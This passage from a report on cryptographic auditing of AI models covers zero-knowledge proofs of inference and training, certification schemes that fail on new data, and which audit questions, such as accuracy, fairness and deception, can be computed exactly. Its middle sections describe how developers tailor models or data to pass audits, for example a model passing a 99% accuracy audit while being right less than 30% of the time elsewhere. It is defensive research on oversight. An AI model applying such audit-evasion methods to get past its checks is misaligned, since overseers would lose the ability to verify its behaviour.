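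Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how well the finished model does on text the auditor chooses, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But unlike ZKAudit, their method doesn't protect against undisclosed training data, so that access gap remains for frontier models.

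### Certificates that fail on new data

A valid proof can still give a misleading picture of a model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six at least partly vulnerable to this. Three of the six had no protection, and the other three would be vulnerable if auditors used public test data, as the papers proposing them suggest.

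The cryptography in these schemes works, but the schemes also assume that good results on the audit data will carry over to new data. That assumption can fail if a developer knows the test before committing to a model, because the developer can then prepare a model that passes and behaves differently elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right less than 30% of the time on new examples of the same kind. An insurer could use such a model to pass an accuracy audit and then wrongly refuse most claims.

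Proving that training followed the correct procedure does not prevent a developer from tailoring the training data to pass an audit, because the developer still chooses that data. Statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data do not reliably reveal the tailoring, and developers sometimes needed to know only a small part of the audit data to do it. Privacy certificates can fail even when the developer has seen none of the audit data, because they depend on assumptions about the training data, which the developer controls.

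Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of security, under which a model should pass only if it has the required property on the whole population of cases, within a small margin of error. They prove that a general procedure meets this definition. In this procedure, the developer first commits to its model, and the auditor then tests the model on fresh data independent of both the model and its training data. Liang and colleagues' system follows the same order, although an auditor who used it with a well-known public benchmark would lose much of the benefit.

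By the sampling formula above, an auditor needs about 6,600 new examples to estimate a model's accuracy to within two percentage points with 99% confidence. Once the developer has seen these examples, they are no longer safe to use on the developer's next model, so fresh data is a recurring expense. Hiding the examples in an enclave, or through multi-party computation, would let the auditor reuse them.

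In *P2NIA* (2025), the developer gives the auditor anonymised or synthetic records, which the auditor uses to estimate how fairly the model treats different groups. This protects the people in the original records, and in experiments on two datasets the estimates were significantly more accurate than those from black-box audits. But the auditor has to assume that the developer produced the records honestly, when a developer could instead invent records of fair decisions. Luck and colleagues class the scheme among the three without protection.

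A developer could commit to its real records and prove that it correctly generated the synthetic records from them. The auditor would still need separate evidence that the real records were complete.

### Exact questions and judgments

Cryptographic proofs suit questions for which the auditor and developer can agree on a formula. In a fairness audit, for example, the developer can prove that the gap between a model's approval rates for two groups is below an agreed limit, without either side needing an AI model to interpret anything.

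| Question | Exact calculation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model accurate? | Share of errors on fresh examples | Whether the auditor's answers are right |
| Does it treat two groups equally? | Difference in approval rates | Whether this is the right measure of fairness |
| Did the developer train on this work? | Comparison with every committed training example | Whether the developer committed to all its data, unless it also proves the training |
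| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Probability that the model gives to a chosen refusal | Whether a differently worded reply would help a criminal |
| Does the code do what a paper describes? | None known | The whole question |
| Does the model deceive people? | None known | The whole question |

The capability gap is not a problem for the exact questions, because the auditor only has to check a proof, which an ordinary computer can do however capable the audited system is. The auditor still needs expertise to choose a good question and, when the question is about accuracy, to know the correct answers.

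Software can compare a book with every training example and determine exactly whether any exceeds a fixed level of similarity, but whether that level amounts to copying is a legal judgment. Without access to committed training data, an auditor could use Liang and colleagues' method to measure how well the model predicts the book's text. Unusually good predictions would suggest, but not prove, that the model trained on the book.

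Proofs can still help with questions that require judgment. A developer could commit to its private records, run an agreed open-weight model on them and prove that the model answered "no" when asked whether the company handles its customers' data carelessly. This would replace trust in an enclave with a cryptographic guarantee that the developer ran the agreed model on the committed records, although the model could still have misread them.

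Proofs could widen the capability gap for such judgments, because proving takes less computation for small models and short texts. Sable's longest test was 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's results are for 1,024. Many of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI ran to several million. An auditor who split one into provable pieces would need a model that could recognise wrongdoing from a fragment, or a way to connect its findings across hundreds of them.
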